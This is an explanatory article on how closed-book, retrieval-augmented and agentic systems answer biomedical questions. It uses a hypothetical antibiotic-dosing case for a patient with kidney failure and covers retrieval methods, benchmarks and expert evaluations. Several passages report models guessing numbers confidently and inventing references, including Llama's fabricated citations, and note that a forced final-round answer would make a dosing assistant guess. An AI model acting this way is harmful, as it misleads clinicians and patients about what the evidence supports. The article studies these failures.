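# Retrieval-augmented and agentic biomedical question answering, and how its failures differ from those of closed-book models

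## Answering medical questions from memory and from documents

Biomedical question answering is the task of answering questions about health, disease and biology asked in ordinary language. Doctors ask such questions while treating patients, patients ask about their own health, and researchers ask about the published literature. Large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, now answer many of these questions. Some systems rely only on what the model learned in training, while others search documents first and answer from what they find.

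The three main designs are closed-book models, single-pass retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and agentic RAG. A closed-book model is a language model that answers without being given any documents. It relies on its parametric knowledge, which is what it can recall from its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. In RAG, a retriever searches a document collection, called the corpus, and ranks passages (short pieces of documents). The model then receives the question along with the highest-ranked passages, called the top-k. Single-pass RAG searches once and answers once. In agentic RAG, the model decides step by step whether to search again, what to search for and when to answer.

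In a hypothetical case, a 74-year-old woman with severe kidney failure has a serious infection, and her doctor wants to give an antibiotic that leaves the body mainly through the kidneys. The right dose depends on how much kidney function she has left and whether she is on dialysis. The usual dose could build up to toxic levels, and too small a dose would leave the infection untreated.

### The model without documents

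A closed-book model receives only the doctor's question and answers it without looking anything up. It writes the answer word by word, and its weights and the text so far determine how probable each next word is. If the dosing table for this antibiotic appeared many times in the training text, the model will usually give the right dose. If the training text mostly discussed the standard dose, the model may give the dose for a patient with healthy kidneys, or for a related drug, in a sentence that reads as well as a correct one.

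Even strong models recall medical facts unevenly. In *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 without any documents. It answered 84% of US medical exam questions correctly, but only 40% of questions about what published studies had found, where guessing among the three possible answers would have scored about 33%. A likely reason is that exam material recurs throughout textbooks and revision notes, whereas a single study's result may appear in training text once or never. Doses for unusual patients probably fall somewhere in between.

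A closed-book model can fail the doctor in four ways:

- It never learned the fact, or it misremembers it. It may give the dose for moderate kidney failure when the patient's is severe, or swap two drugs with similar names.
- It learned a fact that has since changed. If the manufacturer lowered the dose after the model's training ended, the model will go on giving the old one.
- It guesses. The model has no reliable basis for a number but produces one anyway, in the same confident tone it uses for facts it recalls well. The better response would be abstention, which means declining to answer because the evidence or the model's knowledge is insufficient.
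- It invents a reference. When the doctor asks for a source, the model can write a plausible title, journal and year for an article that does not exist.

These failures often occur together. When a model recalls a dose incorrectly and fabricates a paper to support it, the doctor is worse off than if the model had given the same dose without a citation, because the citation makes it look as though someone has already checked the dose.

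Guessing is the easiest of the four to measure across many models, and it remains common. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual recall from an independent testing firm, with questions in six fields including health. The firm reports a "hallucination rate", which it defines as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rate therefore covers only the questions a model did not get right, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer to them instead of a partial one or an admission that it did not know. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's flagship GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5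 and the older GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

The 59% and 11% rates are shares of the questions a model did not get right, not of all its answers. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right, and 11% of the remaining 42% is about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best recall on the test, with 79% right. Its net score of 67, which wrong answers lower, implies about 12 wrong answers per 100. It gave more than twice as many wrong answers as Gemini because it seldom declined to answer. Which model suits the doctor depends on whether she will check the number. The published rates also pool all six fields, and a rate for drug doses alone might be quite different.

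### One search, then an answer

Giving a model documents could help with most of these problems. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for doing so. First, medical knowledge keeps changing after a model's training ends, and the paper cites an evaluation in which language models struggled with questions about newly approved drugs. Second, doctors need evidence they can check, especially when a case is uncertain or the stakes are high. Documents can also compensate for uneven recall, because a fact that was too rare in the training text for the model to retain needs to appear only once in the corpus, provided the search finds it.

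The name and the basic design come from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They objected to purely parametric knowledge because nobody can easily revise or extend it, and because it gives little insight into why a model produced a particular answer. Their system paired a language model with an index of Wikipedia, which they cut into 21 million pieces of 100 words each. Given a question *x*, the retriever picked the top-k pieces and gave each piece *z* a probability. The model then worked out how probable an answer *y* would be if it read that piece, and the system added up the results:

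$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_{\text{retriever}}(z \mid x)\; p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x, z)$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the retriever returns three passages for the kidney question with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first discusses the standard dose, and the other two discuss kidney failure. Given each passage in turn, the model assigns the reduced dose probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, for a weighted total of 0.06 + 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.39. If it assigns the standard dose 0.85, 0.1 and 0.05, that total is about 0.55, and the model gives the wrong dose. This happens because the retriever put most of its weight on the first passage, even though the other two supported the right answer.

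On Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions, the system of Lewis and colleagues gave the exact answer 44.5% of the time, against 36.6% for the best closed-book model in their comparison, which was far larger. Replacing the index with a newer one updated what the system could answer, without retraining. When none of the retrieved documents contained the correct answer, the system still got 11.8% of questions right by drawing on its weights. Because the model still uses what it learned in training, a medical system that searches can fail in any of the ways a closed-book model does.

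Most current systems drop the formula. Xiong and colleagues' medical toolkit places the retrieved passages, 32 by default, before the question and asks the model to reason its way to an answer. This works with almost any language model and requires no joint training, but it doesn't show how much weight each passage carried.

Medical researchers adopted retrieval augmentation quickly. Almanac, an early system, gave a language model access to curated guidelines and treatment recommendations. Clinfo.ai, an open-source web application, answered clinical questions from articles in PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature. Xiong and colleagues assembled a much larger corpus of 54 million passages from PubMed abstracts, textbooks, Wikipedia and StatPearls, a clinical reference work.

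Single-pass RAG would send the doctor's kidney question to the retriever in her own words. The retriever compares the question with the passages in the corpus and returns perhaps sixteen. A program adds these to the model's input with an instruction to answer from them and cite them, and the model writes its reply. If the retrieved passages include the right part of the current drug label, the doctor gets the reduced dose and a passage she can open and read. That would address the problems of outdated, forgotten and unsupported doses.

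The search may also return passages that don't fully answer the question. The sixteen passages might cover the standard dose, a trial in children and a different antibiotic of the same class. Or the retriever may find the right table, but the table lists doses by creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function that the doctor did not mention. A single-pass system cannot search again, so the model must answer from inadequate passages, fill the gaps from its weights, or abstain. Kim and colleagues found that conventional medical RAG could lower the quality of answers compared with the same models without retrieval.

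### Searching in steps

*Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine with Iterative Follow-up Questions* (2024) reported that most medical RAG systems still searched only once, and introduced a method that lets the model ask follow-up queries. The main reason for searching more than once was to answer complex questions. *Hybrid-IR* (2026), a system for complex medical questions, is based on the observation that one search often fails to gather all the relevant information. It splits the question into sub-questions, keeps a running record of each sub-question and its answer, and in later rounds asks only about what is still missing.

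*SoK* (2026), a survey of agentic RAG, defines a system as agentic if the model chooses when to search and what query to send, and judges whether the results serve the overall goal. Searching several times is not enough. Some early systems searched on a fixed schedule, such as after a set number of words of output. FLARE, a method described in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), writes one sentence at a time and searches when the model has low confidence in the next sentence.

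A prompt can set up much of an iterative retrieval loop. The prompt in *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (2026) gives the model a multiple-choice question, retrieved pages and its notes from earlier rounds. If the model has enough information, it must answer with a brief justification. If not, it must write a better search query and summarise its findings so far, and the system runs another round.

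For the kidney question, the first search in such a loop might return the label's table of doses by creatinine clearance. The model does not have the patient's value, and whether it can get it depends on its tools. The system in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), which works on the hospital records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, can retrieve laboratory values by type and date and run fixed-formula calculators. Similar tools could find the woman's latest blood result and estimate her kidney function. If the records also showed that she is on dialysis, the model would search again for dosing around dialysis sessions and cite both the label and the dialysis guidance in its answer. A single search on the doctor's original question would probably have missed the dialysis guidance, because the question did not mention dialysis.

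Each extra round takes more time, because it repeats both retrieval and generation, and adds another chance for error. If the model misreads the blood result in the second step, the third search will look for the wrong dose and may well find a genuine document that supports it. Limiting the number of rounds can force the model to answer without the information it needs. In the multiple-choice system above, the prompt for the last round requires an answer. That makes sense when one of the printed options is always correct, but a dosing assistant with the same rule would have to guess a number even when its own notes showed that the number was still missing.

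Deep research agents extend the same loop by running many searches over many sources and, as *ITER* (2026) describes, combining what they find into an answer or a report. This would be excessive for the kidney question, but it suits a researcher who wants to know what all the trials of the antibiotic in kidney failure found.

### The test sets

Most evaluations of these designs use a few shared question sets. MedQA contains multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, many of which briefly describe a patient's case. PubMedQA contains yes/no/maybe questions about the findings of published studies. BioASQ is a long-running challenge with questions written by biomedical experts, and many evaluations use only its yes/no questions. OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations, and graders score a model's replies against criteria that physicians wrote.

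Small choices in a benchmark's set-up change what its scores measure. PubMedQA comes with the abstract that answers each question, so a model that receives the abstract is tested on reading comprehension. Xiong and colleagues removed the abstracts, so their version tested recall or search instead. They also hid the multiple-choice options from the retriever, on the grounds that real questions arrive without them. Including four candidate answers in the search would give the retriever an advantage it wouldn't have with a doctor's question.

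Exam questions now distinguish between systems much less well than they used to. The GPT-4 score of 84% dates from early 2024, and the strongest models now get close to the maximum score without any documents. On such questions, a search can add little even when it works perfectly, and it can still make answers worse. If retrieval doesn't change a model's MedQA score, that is therefore weak evidence about whether documents would help with questions about a new drug or an obscure dose.

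In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a test from real hospital data and found that even advanced models did much worse on actual clinical decisions than on exams. They argue that exam-style benchmarks leave out context a clinician would need, and that scores on open-ended benchmarks such as HealthBench can shift with the evaluator. An exam version of the kidney question would give the woman's creatinine clearance and offer four doses, one of them correct. The doctor's version has no options and leaves out the clearance, so a system has to notice what is missing before it can answer safely.

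## How a system finds medical passages

Whether documents help with the kidney question depends largely on choices the system's designers make before the doctor asks it. They choose a corpus, split it into passages and build an index so that a program can search millions of passages quickly. When the question arrives, many systems also filter or reorder the retriever's list before passing it to the model. Any of these steps can exclude the passage that gives the reduced dose.

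### Choosing a corpus

Xiong and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, with each of four sources and with all four together. The last two columns give the percentage of questions it answered correctly.

| Corpus | Documents | Passages | Average passage (tokens) | PubMedQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 36.0 | 65.0 |
| PubMed abstracts | 23.9 million | 23.9 million | 296 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
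| StatPearls | 9,300 | 301,200 | 119 | 30.6 | 65.1 |
| Textbooks | 18 | 125,800 | 182 | 30.4 | 66.1 |
| Wikipedia | 6.5 million | 29.9 million | 162 | 31.0 | 65.0 |
| All four | 30.4 million | 54.2 million | 221 | 67.4 | 66.6 |

PubMed contains the abstracts of the studies that PubMedQA asks about, so searching it nearly doubled the model's score. Searching any of the other three sources gave a lower score than using no retrieval. Those passages were probably about the right disease but did not report the study in question. On MedQA's exam questions, the choice of corpus made almost no difference.

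None of these sources is a collection of manufacturers' drug labels, so a search would find the kidney patient's dose only if StatPearls, a textbook or an abstract gave it. Kim and colleagues added 723,000 passages from clinical guidelines, including those of the World Health Organization and Britain's NICE. When they tested two of Meta's Llama models with different corpora, only the full mixture improved results on every type of question. Using Wikipedia alone, or medical reference works alone, lowered accuracy on published clinical cases.

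A hospital can also index its own patients' records. In *Improving Retrieval Augmented Generation for Health Care by Fine-Tuning Clinical Embedding Models*, Arzideh, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) worked with 400,000 discharge letters, radiology and pathology reports, and operation notes from University Hospital Essen in Germany.

A system can also retrieve passages from online consultations. Muhetaer, Yusupu and colleagues (2025), in *Medical QA dialogue datasets in RAG systems performance evaluation and ChatGPT optimization*, indexed 58,897 Chinese conversations between doctors and patients asking about cancer. When ChatGPT-3.5 used these conversations, its answers shared 12.6% more of their wording with real doctors' replies, and medical experts rated them as more accurate. The increase in shared wording is weak evidence of better advice, because a model that copies the phrasing of similar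 replies will score higher whether or not its advice is right.

### Cutting documents into passages

An abstract is short enough to serve as a single passage. Longer documents must be split, and where they are split affects what a search can return. Arzideh and colleagues limited passages to 450 characters and let neighbouring passages share up to 80, so that a sentence near a split would be more likely to appear whole in one of them. Their program split the text at paragraph breaks where possible, then at line breaks, then between words, turning the 400,000 documents into 3.2 million passages.

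Short passages can lose their context. In a drug label, the heading "patients on haemodialysis" might end up in one passage and the dose in the next, and neither alone would answer the doctor's question. Arzideh and colleagues warn that splitting can also separate a negation from what it negates, or a diagnosis at the start of a letter from the treatment plan at the end. But longer passages bring in more irrelevant text. Even with 450-character passages, a language model acting as judge classed about three quarters of the retrieved text as irrelevant, because clinical notes pack many separate facts into a few lines.

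*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering on a Heart Failure Dataset* (Zhang, Phan and colleagues, 2026) compared retrieving sentences with retrieving paragraphs from a Canadian website for heart failure patients. For factual questions, the top 30 sentences contained 72% of the sentences that made up the reference answers, and the top 10 paragraphs contained 87%. Ten paragraphs may hold more text than 30 sentences, which would explain part of the gain. The model's answers matched the references better still when it received whole web pages, which is practical for a small website but much less so for textbooks.

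### Ranking by shared words

The oldest method still in wide use is BM25, which scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. Its index works like the one at the back of a book, listing the passages that contain each word. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, derive the method from a probabilistic model of relevance. A common form of the formula is

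$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\right)\cdot\frac{f_{t,d}\,(k_1+1)}{f_{t,d}+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

- The sum runs over every word *t* in the question *q*. A word that does not occur in passage *d* adds nothing.
- *N* is the number of passages in the corpus and *n* the number that contain the word. The logarithm is therefore large for a rare word such as "dialysis" and close to zero for "the".
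- *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the passage. Each repeat adds less than the one before, and the constant *k₁*, often 1.2, sets how quickly the gain levels off.
- |*d*| is the length of the passage and *L* the average length. A long passage contains more words by chance, so the formula marks it down, and the constant *b*, often 0.75, sets by how much.

Suppose a corpus has a million passages, of which 20,000 contain "dialysis" and 100,000 contain "dose". The logarithms are about 3.9 and 2.3. A passage of average length with "dialysis" once and "dose" twice scores 3.9 × 1 + 2.3 × 1.375, or about 7.1. A passage that repeats "dose" ten times without mentioning dialysis scores about 4.5. A passage that gives the right dose "during renal replacement therapy" and uses the word "dose" twice scores about 3.2, because BM25 cannot connect that phrase with dialysis.

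The documentation of Xapian, an open-source search library, gives a longer version with an extra factor for words that the query repeats. This factor matters little for a one-line question but more for a pasted case history.

### Ranking by meaning

Dense retrieval was designed to get around this dependence on exact words. A neural network called an encoder turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, and training gives texts with related meanings similar vectors. The relevance of a passage is the inner product of its vector with the question's vector. The program multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results:

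$$\text{Rel}(q,d)=E(q)^{\top}E(d)=\sum_j E(q)_j\,E(d)_j$$

In a made-up example with two-number vectors, a question at (2, 1) and a passage at (3, 0) have a dot product of 2 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 6. A second passage at (1, 3) scores 5 and ranks lower. The system can compute all the passage vectors in advance, so for each new question it only has to run the encoder once and search for the largest dot products.

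The best-known medical example is MedCPT, from the US National Library of Medicine, which runs PubMed. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *MedCPT*, took three years of search logs and paired each query with the articles that users clicked on, which gave 255 million pairs. They trained one encoder for queries and another for articles. In each training step, the program takes a batch of pairs and treats every other article in the batch as a wrong answer to a given query. The loss for query *i*, the quantity that training reduces, is

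$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\ln\frac{\exp\left(E(q_i)^{\top}E(d_i)\right)}{\sum_{m}\exp\left(E(q_i)^{\top}E(d_m)\right)}$$

where *dᵢ* is the article the user clicked and the sum covers all the articles in the batch. If the batch held only the two passages above and the user had clicked the first, the fraction would be 0.73 and the loss 0.31. Lowering the loss means raising the clicked article's score relative to the others. A matching loss compares each article with all the queries in the batch, and pairs with more clicks count for more.

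Clicks are plentiful, but they come from people using a literature search engine. After Jin and colleagues removed searches for authors and journals, 79 million of the remaining 87 million queries were simple keyword searches. These are quite different from a doctor's full sentence or a worried patient's paragraph.

MedCPT's encoders alone did no better than BM25. On five biomedical search tests, where a higher score means that relevant articles appear nearer the top, they averaged 0.443 and BM25 averaged 0.454. Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 answered 70.1% of questions correctly with either retriever when the corpus combined all four sources. Dense retrieval also makes mistakes that word matching would avoid. Jin and colleagues report that a search for the gene MAP3K3 also returns articles that mention only MAP3K7. A dose search could go wrong in the same way if the retriever returned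 the table for a closely related antibiotic.

### Combining and reranking

Because BM25 and dense retrieval tend to miss different passages, many systems run both and merge the lists. Their scores are on unrelated scales, so adding a BM25 score of 7.1 to an inner product of 6 would be meaningless. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, avoid the problem by using only each passage's position in each list:

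$$\text{score}(d)=\sum_{r}\frac{1}{60+\text{rank}_r(d)}$$

A passage that one retriever ranks 1st and the other ranks 10th scores 1/61 + 1/70 = 0.0307, which is lower than the 2/63 = 0.0317 scored by a passage that both rank 3rd. Adding 60 to each rank keeps a single retriever's top choice from dominating. Cormack and colleagues chose 60 in a pilot test and found that the exact value mattered little.

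The formula favours passages that both retrievers find, sometimes too much. If only BM25 finds the passage with the exact drug name and ranks it 1st, that passage scores 1/61 = 0.0164, slightly less than the 0.0165 for a passage that both retrievers rank 61st. Fusion can also pass on a weak retriever's mistakes. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, merging four retrievers gave the best average on the combined corpus, 71.6%. On Wikipedia, where one of the four performed badly, merging only BM25 and MedCPT worked better.

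A reranker, or cross-encoder, processes the question and the passage together, while encoders process them separately. It can therefore compare them word by word, but it is too slow to run on millions of passages, so systems apply it only to the first few dozen or few hundred results. Jin and colleagues trained MedCPT's reranker on 18 million pairs from the longer queries and took its wrong answers from articles that the MedCPT encoders had ranked highly. Adding the reranker raised the average on the five tests from 0.443 to 0.510. BM25 followed by a small general-purpose reranker reached 0.497, so most of the advantage over plain BM25 came from reranking itself.

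In Zhang and colleagues' heart failure test, the choice of retriever made a large difference. For factual questions, MedCPT's cross-encoder placed the right page among the top seven 94% of the time, against 69% for BM25 and 37% for BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text but not on search. Knowing medical vocabulary isn't enough to make a good retriever. The test had only 109 questions, though, and GPT-3.5 wrote them from the same web pages the systems searched, which probably made the pages easier to find than they would be with real patients' questions.

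Adding more stages does not always help. Muhetaer and colleagues got the best balance of quality and speed from reranking alone. When they fused the lists before reranking, the fusion added noise and did not improve the answers.

### Measuring a search

Kim and colleagues define three measures of search performance using must-have statements, the individual facts that an adequate answer has to contain. A passage is relevant if it fully or partly supports at least one of these statements.

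- Precision@k is the share of the top-k passages that are relevant.
- Coverage@k is the share of must-have statements that at least one of the top-k passages supports.
- Miss@k is the share of questions for which none of the top-k passages is relevant.

Take three invented questions with four passages each:

| Question | Relevant passages | Precision@4 | Statements supported | Coverage@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
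| Antibiotic dose in kidney failure | 2 of 4 | 50% | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Whether a rash is contagious | 1 of 4 | 25% | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| Interaction with a new drug | 0 of 4 | 0% | 0 of 3 | 0% |
| Average | | 25% | | 42% |

One question in three has no relevant passage, so miss@4 is 33%. The kidney question has the highest precision but poor coverage, because both relevant passages contain the same fact, that the dose depends on kidney function, and neither contains the dose. The rash question needs only one relevant passage. Raising k never lowers coverage, but it usually lowers precision because later passages tend to be less relevant. In the expert evaluation by Kim and colleagues, only about a fifth of the top 16 passages were relevant.

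These measures require people to judge every passage. Recall@k takes less work because it uses only a set of questions whose source passage is already known. It measures how often that passage appears in the top k results. A search that misses the source passage counts as a failure, even if another passage in the list answers the question equally well.

### Why medicine is hard to search

Medical terms often have several synonyms, and many abbreviations are ambiguous. "MI" and "myocardial infarction" both mean a heart attack, while "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis. Patients also use their own terms, such as "water pill" for a diuretic. Dense retrieval helps with synonyms if its training data connected them, but a short abbreviation provides little context for identifying the intended meaning.

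PubMed presents a different problem because the corpus described above contains abstracts, not full articles. An abstract might report that a reduced dose was safe in kidney failure but give the dose only in a table in the paper. Even if the retriever ranked the best possible abstract first, the model would still lack the number. Xiong and colleagues suggest adding full-text articles, which would make the corpus larger and make how a system splits its documents more important.

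The hardest cases need clinical reasoning before the search. A question might describe a child's fever, rash and blood results and ask for the diagnosis. Answering it may require a passage on how to tell two infections apart, but that passage may share little with the question, which names neither infection. Kim and colleagues point out that retrievers rank passages by similarity to the question, so they can return passages that are on topic but lack the needed evidence. Replacing MedCPT with a newer general-purpose encoder did not consistently improve their results.

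Varshney and Yadav (2026), in *TriageRAG*, measured how often a search fails in medicine and in other fields. They had a small language model write questions from passages in each corpus and kept those it could answer when given the passage. A general-purpose dense retriever then returned five passages for each question. These included the source passage for only 48% of questions in medicine, compared with 84% to 89% in computer science and general science.

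Some of that gap comes from the test's set-up. The medical corpus had 950,746 passages, against 10,863 for science and 6,237 for computer science, so the retriever had to pick five passages from a pool roughly 90 to 150 times larger. Many of the questions were also not specific to their source passage, so another passage might have answered them. The test therefore doesn't show that medical language alone makes searching harder. But real medical systems search corpora this large or larger, so they may have similar trouble finding the right passage.

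Varshney and Yadav also tested the model on each question without documents. It could reliably answer about 41% of the medical questions from memory, and a failed search matters less for those. For 29% of the medical questions, the model could not reliably answer from memory and the search did not supply the evidence, compared with 7% in the other two fields.

### Training the retriever on medical questions

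Varshney and Yadav trained a retriever on the questions it had failed, but recall@5 on their medical questions fell from 0.48 to 0.34, and average accuracy on six medical benchmarks fell from 64.8% to 59.1%. They think the training taught the encoder arbitrary links because many of the failed questions did not really belong to one passage. In computer science, the same procedure raised recall from 0.87 to 0.92 on questions written by a model but still lowered accuracy on benchmark questions written by people.

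Arzideh and colleagues had more success with far more data. A language model wrote five questions for each passage of the Essen records, and after automatic filtering the researchers trained a multilingual encoder on 8.8 million question–passage pairs. Training raised the encoder's mean average precision from 0.14 to 0.27 in a search of 173,933 passages from 26,358 patients. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages appear near the top of the list.

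The gain from training the encoder nearly disappeared when the search covered only one patient's file. The system's answers scored 0.781 for similarity to the reference answers with the trained encoder and 0.778 with the original. A patient's file usually had fewer than 30 passages, and the original encoder already found the right ones. This kind of training would therefore help a researcher looking for similar cases across a hospital's records much more than a doctor looking up one patient's kidney function.

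Several features of the study make the improvement from 0.14 to 0.27 hard to generalise. A physician who checked 200 of the training pairs found that 24% were flawed, mostly because the passage did not contain the answer. The same model wrote the training and test questions, so the encoder may have partly learned that model's style. The large search test used only questions that the model had written more than once, which favours generic ones such as "What is the diagnosis?". The researchers did not compare their encoder with BM25, which might do well on hospital notes full of exact drug names and codes.

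### Rewriting the query and filtering the results

Changing the query is easier than retraining the retriever, and it can change the results completely. Muhetaer and colleagues searched one database twice for each patient, once with the short title of the patient's question and once with the full text. The two searches shared only about five documents on average, and for some patients they shared none.

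Kim and colleagues rewrote queries using the model's own knowledge. The model first answers the question without documents and explains its reasoning, and the system then searches with that explanation instead of the original question. For the kidney patient, the explanation would probably mention creatinine clearance and haemodialysis, terms that appear in dosing guidance but not in the doctor's question. If the question listed symptoms, the explanation would name the likely diseases, so the search could find passages about them.

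The weakness is that a wrong first answer leads to a wrong search. In one of Kim and colleagues' cases, a child had ehrlichiosis, a tick-borne bacterial infection. The model's explanation favoured parvovirus B19, so the search based on it returned no evidence for ehrlichiosis. Such a search may return genuine documents that support the mistake, as when an agent misreads a blood result.

After the search, a filter can remove irrelevant passages. Kim and colleagues trained a small Llama model to judge whether a passage contained evidence that helped answer a question, using 3,200 question–passage pairs labelled by medical experts. The filter checked the top 256 passages and sent the highest-ranked ones it accepted to the model that answers the question. If it rejected them all, that model answered without documents. The filter's F1 score, which combines the share of accepted passages that were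 relevant with the share of relevant passages that were accepted, was 0.62 out of 1, compared with 0.44 for the much larger GPT-4o without this training.

Kim and colleagues tested nine models on five medical question sets, and with both remedies every model was more accurate than with conventional RAG, by 0.4 to 4.5 percentage points. They also checked the searches on 27 published clinical cases, where precision@8 rose from 42% to 54% and coverage@8 from 34% to 41%. More than half of the must-have statements therefore still had no support in the passages the model received. The number of cases without any relevant passage rose from five to six.

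## What the model does with the passages it is given

After retrieval, the model has to identify which passages answer the question, use those and ignore the rest, while retaining relevant facts it learned in training. Most evaluations of medical RAG score only the final answer, so they don't show whether a mistake began in the search or in the model's use of the passages. Kim and colleagues separated the two by asking medical experts to check every stage, from the search to the finished response.

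### Tracing the evidence

The researchers used 200 questions. Half came from patients on an online consultation platform, and half were long case descriptions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, answered each question twice, once from memory and once with the top 16 passages found by MedCPT, for a total of 800 responses. All the prompts asked for citations. The prompt with passages also allowed outside references, so a model that left out information it could have given from memory had not been told to use only the passages.

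Each question had a list of must-have statements, 1,924 in all. Physicians had marked them for the patients' questions, while GPT-4o extracted them from the published explanations for the exam cases. Eighteen experts then made 80,482 judgements:

| Stage | What the experts judged | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Whether each passage supports each must-have statement | 30,784 |
| Selection | Whether each reference in a response comes from each passage | 26,032 |
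| Answer, factuality | Whether each statement in a response is true | 15,970 |
| Answer, completeness | Whether each response contains each must-have statement | 7,696 |

Nine medical students and recent graduates did the first two tasks. Nine residents and fellows, who are doctors in specialist training, did the other two.

The paper appeared in 2025, and a revision dated 4 December 2026 changed some figures and extended the accuracy tests to nine models. The main results below come from the revision, and the finer breakdowns come from the first version, which had one more must-have statement.

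Only 21.8% of the top 16 retrieved passages were relevant, or about 3.5 per question, and 31% of questions had no relevant passages. Together the passages supported 40.7% of the must-have statements (the first version of the paper reported 33%). About 15% of passages were relevant for exam cases, compared with 28% for patients' questions. Kim and colleagues attribute this gap to the long histories and symptom lists in exam cases, which can make it harder for the retriever to match passages to the main point of the question.

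A passage counted as relevant only if it supported a must-have statement, so the search looks worse than it was because passages with other true and useful information counted as irrelevant. But partial support was enough, which makes the search look better than it was. For example, a passage in the experts' training examples equates the antidepressant Lexapro with escitalopram. It counts as partly supporting the statement that escitalopram is sold as Lexapro and Cipralex, although it never mentions Cipralex.

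### Choosing what to cite

The next stage is evidence selection, in which the model chooses which of the supplied passages to cite. Precision is the share of cited passages that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant passages that the model cites. If four of the sixteen passages on the kidney question were relevant, and the model cited five passages, two of them relevant, its precision would be 40% and its recall 50%.

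GPT-4o did about that well, with a precision of 41% and a recall of 48.5%. Llama had a similar precision, 43%, but a recall of only 27.4%. Both models did better than chance, since citing passages at random would have given a precision of about 22%, but both cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones. On average, GPT-4o cited 2.6 irrelevant passages per question, and Llama, which cited fewer passages overall, cited 1.6.

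GPT-4o also relied on the passages more than Llama did. About 90% of its references came from the search, compared with 62% of Llama's. The rest came from memory. The researchers looked for these online and could not find 13% of GPT-4o's or 77% of Llama's. Many of Llama's had invented titles, authors or publications. So supplying documents did not stop the small model from fabricating references, one of the main faults of closed-book answers. The prompt probably contributed by permitting outside references. A system that accepted only citations to supplied passages would block these fabricated references, but the model could still cite the wrong passage.

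### What happened to the answers

When the models were given documents, the share of responses with no factual error fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. The share of individual statements that were true fell by 1.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 1.9 for Llama.

The large drop for GPT-4o's responses and the small one for its statements are compatible because the responses were long, with about 20 checkable statements each. If every statement had the same independent chance *p* of being true, the chance that a response of *n* statements contained no error would be

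$$P(\text{no error}) = p^{\,n}$$

With 20 statements, a *p* of 0.98 gives 67% and a *p* of 0.975 gives 60%, so a drop of half a percentage point per statement makes seven more responses in a hundred fail. Real errors cluster, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it explains why the stricter measure moves so much more.

The share of responses that contained every must-have statement also fell, by 2.5 points for both models. The share of must-have statements that the responses included fell by only 0.4 points for GPT-4o and by 5.4 for Llama. On the full set of exam questions from which the researchers had drawn their sample, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 71.1% to 70.5% and Llama's from 49.4% to 45.8%.

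The six-point drop is a net loss of 12 responses out of 200. If the two sets of responses were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be nearly five points, so chance could easily produce much of the drop. Comparing answers to the same questions usually gives a more precise estimate, but the models also chose their words with some randomness, so another run might have given a different number. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size, because both models did worse with documents on factuality and on completeness, whether the researchers counted responses or statements.

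The experts did not always agree with each other either. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement observed between annotators, *Dₒ*, with the disagreement expected by chance, *Dₑ*:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.93 for matching references to passages, 0.76 for the relevance of passages and 0.74 for completeness, but only 0.51 for factuality. If 92% of statements were true, two experts would disagree on about 15% of them by chance, and an alpha of 0.51 would mean that they disagreed on about 7%. That is several times larger than the differences of 1.6 and 1.9 points between answers with and without documents. The comparison still holds partly because one expert judged all four responses to a question, so a strict or lenient judge affected them equally.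 The absolute rates, such as 68%, are less reliable.

These results come from two 2024 models, tested with one retriever and one search per question. Newer models may choose their citations better. For nearly a third of the questions, the passages did not contain the answer, and an agentic system might have detected this and searched again.

### When irrelevant passages get into the answer

Kim and colleagues linked each statement to the passage it cited and found that statements citing irrelevant passages were more often false. For Llama, 93.8% of statements citing a relevant passage were true, compared with 85.5% of those citing an irrelevant one. The gap was much smaller for GPT-4o, at 97.1% and 95.2%.

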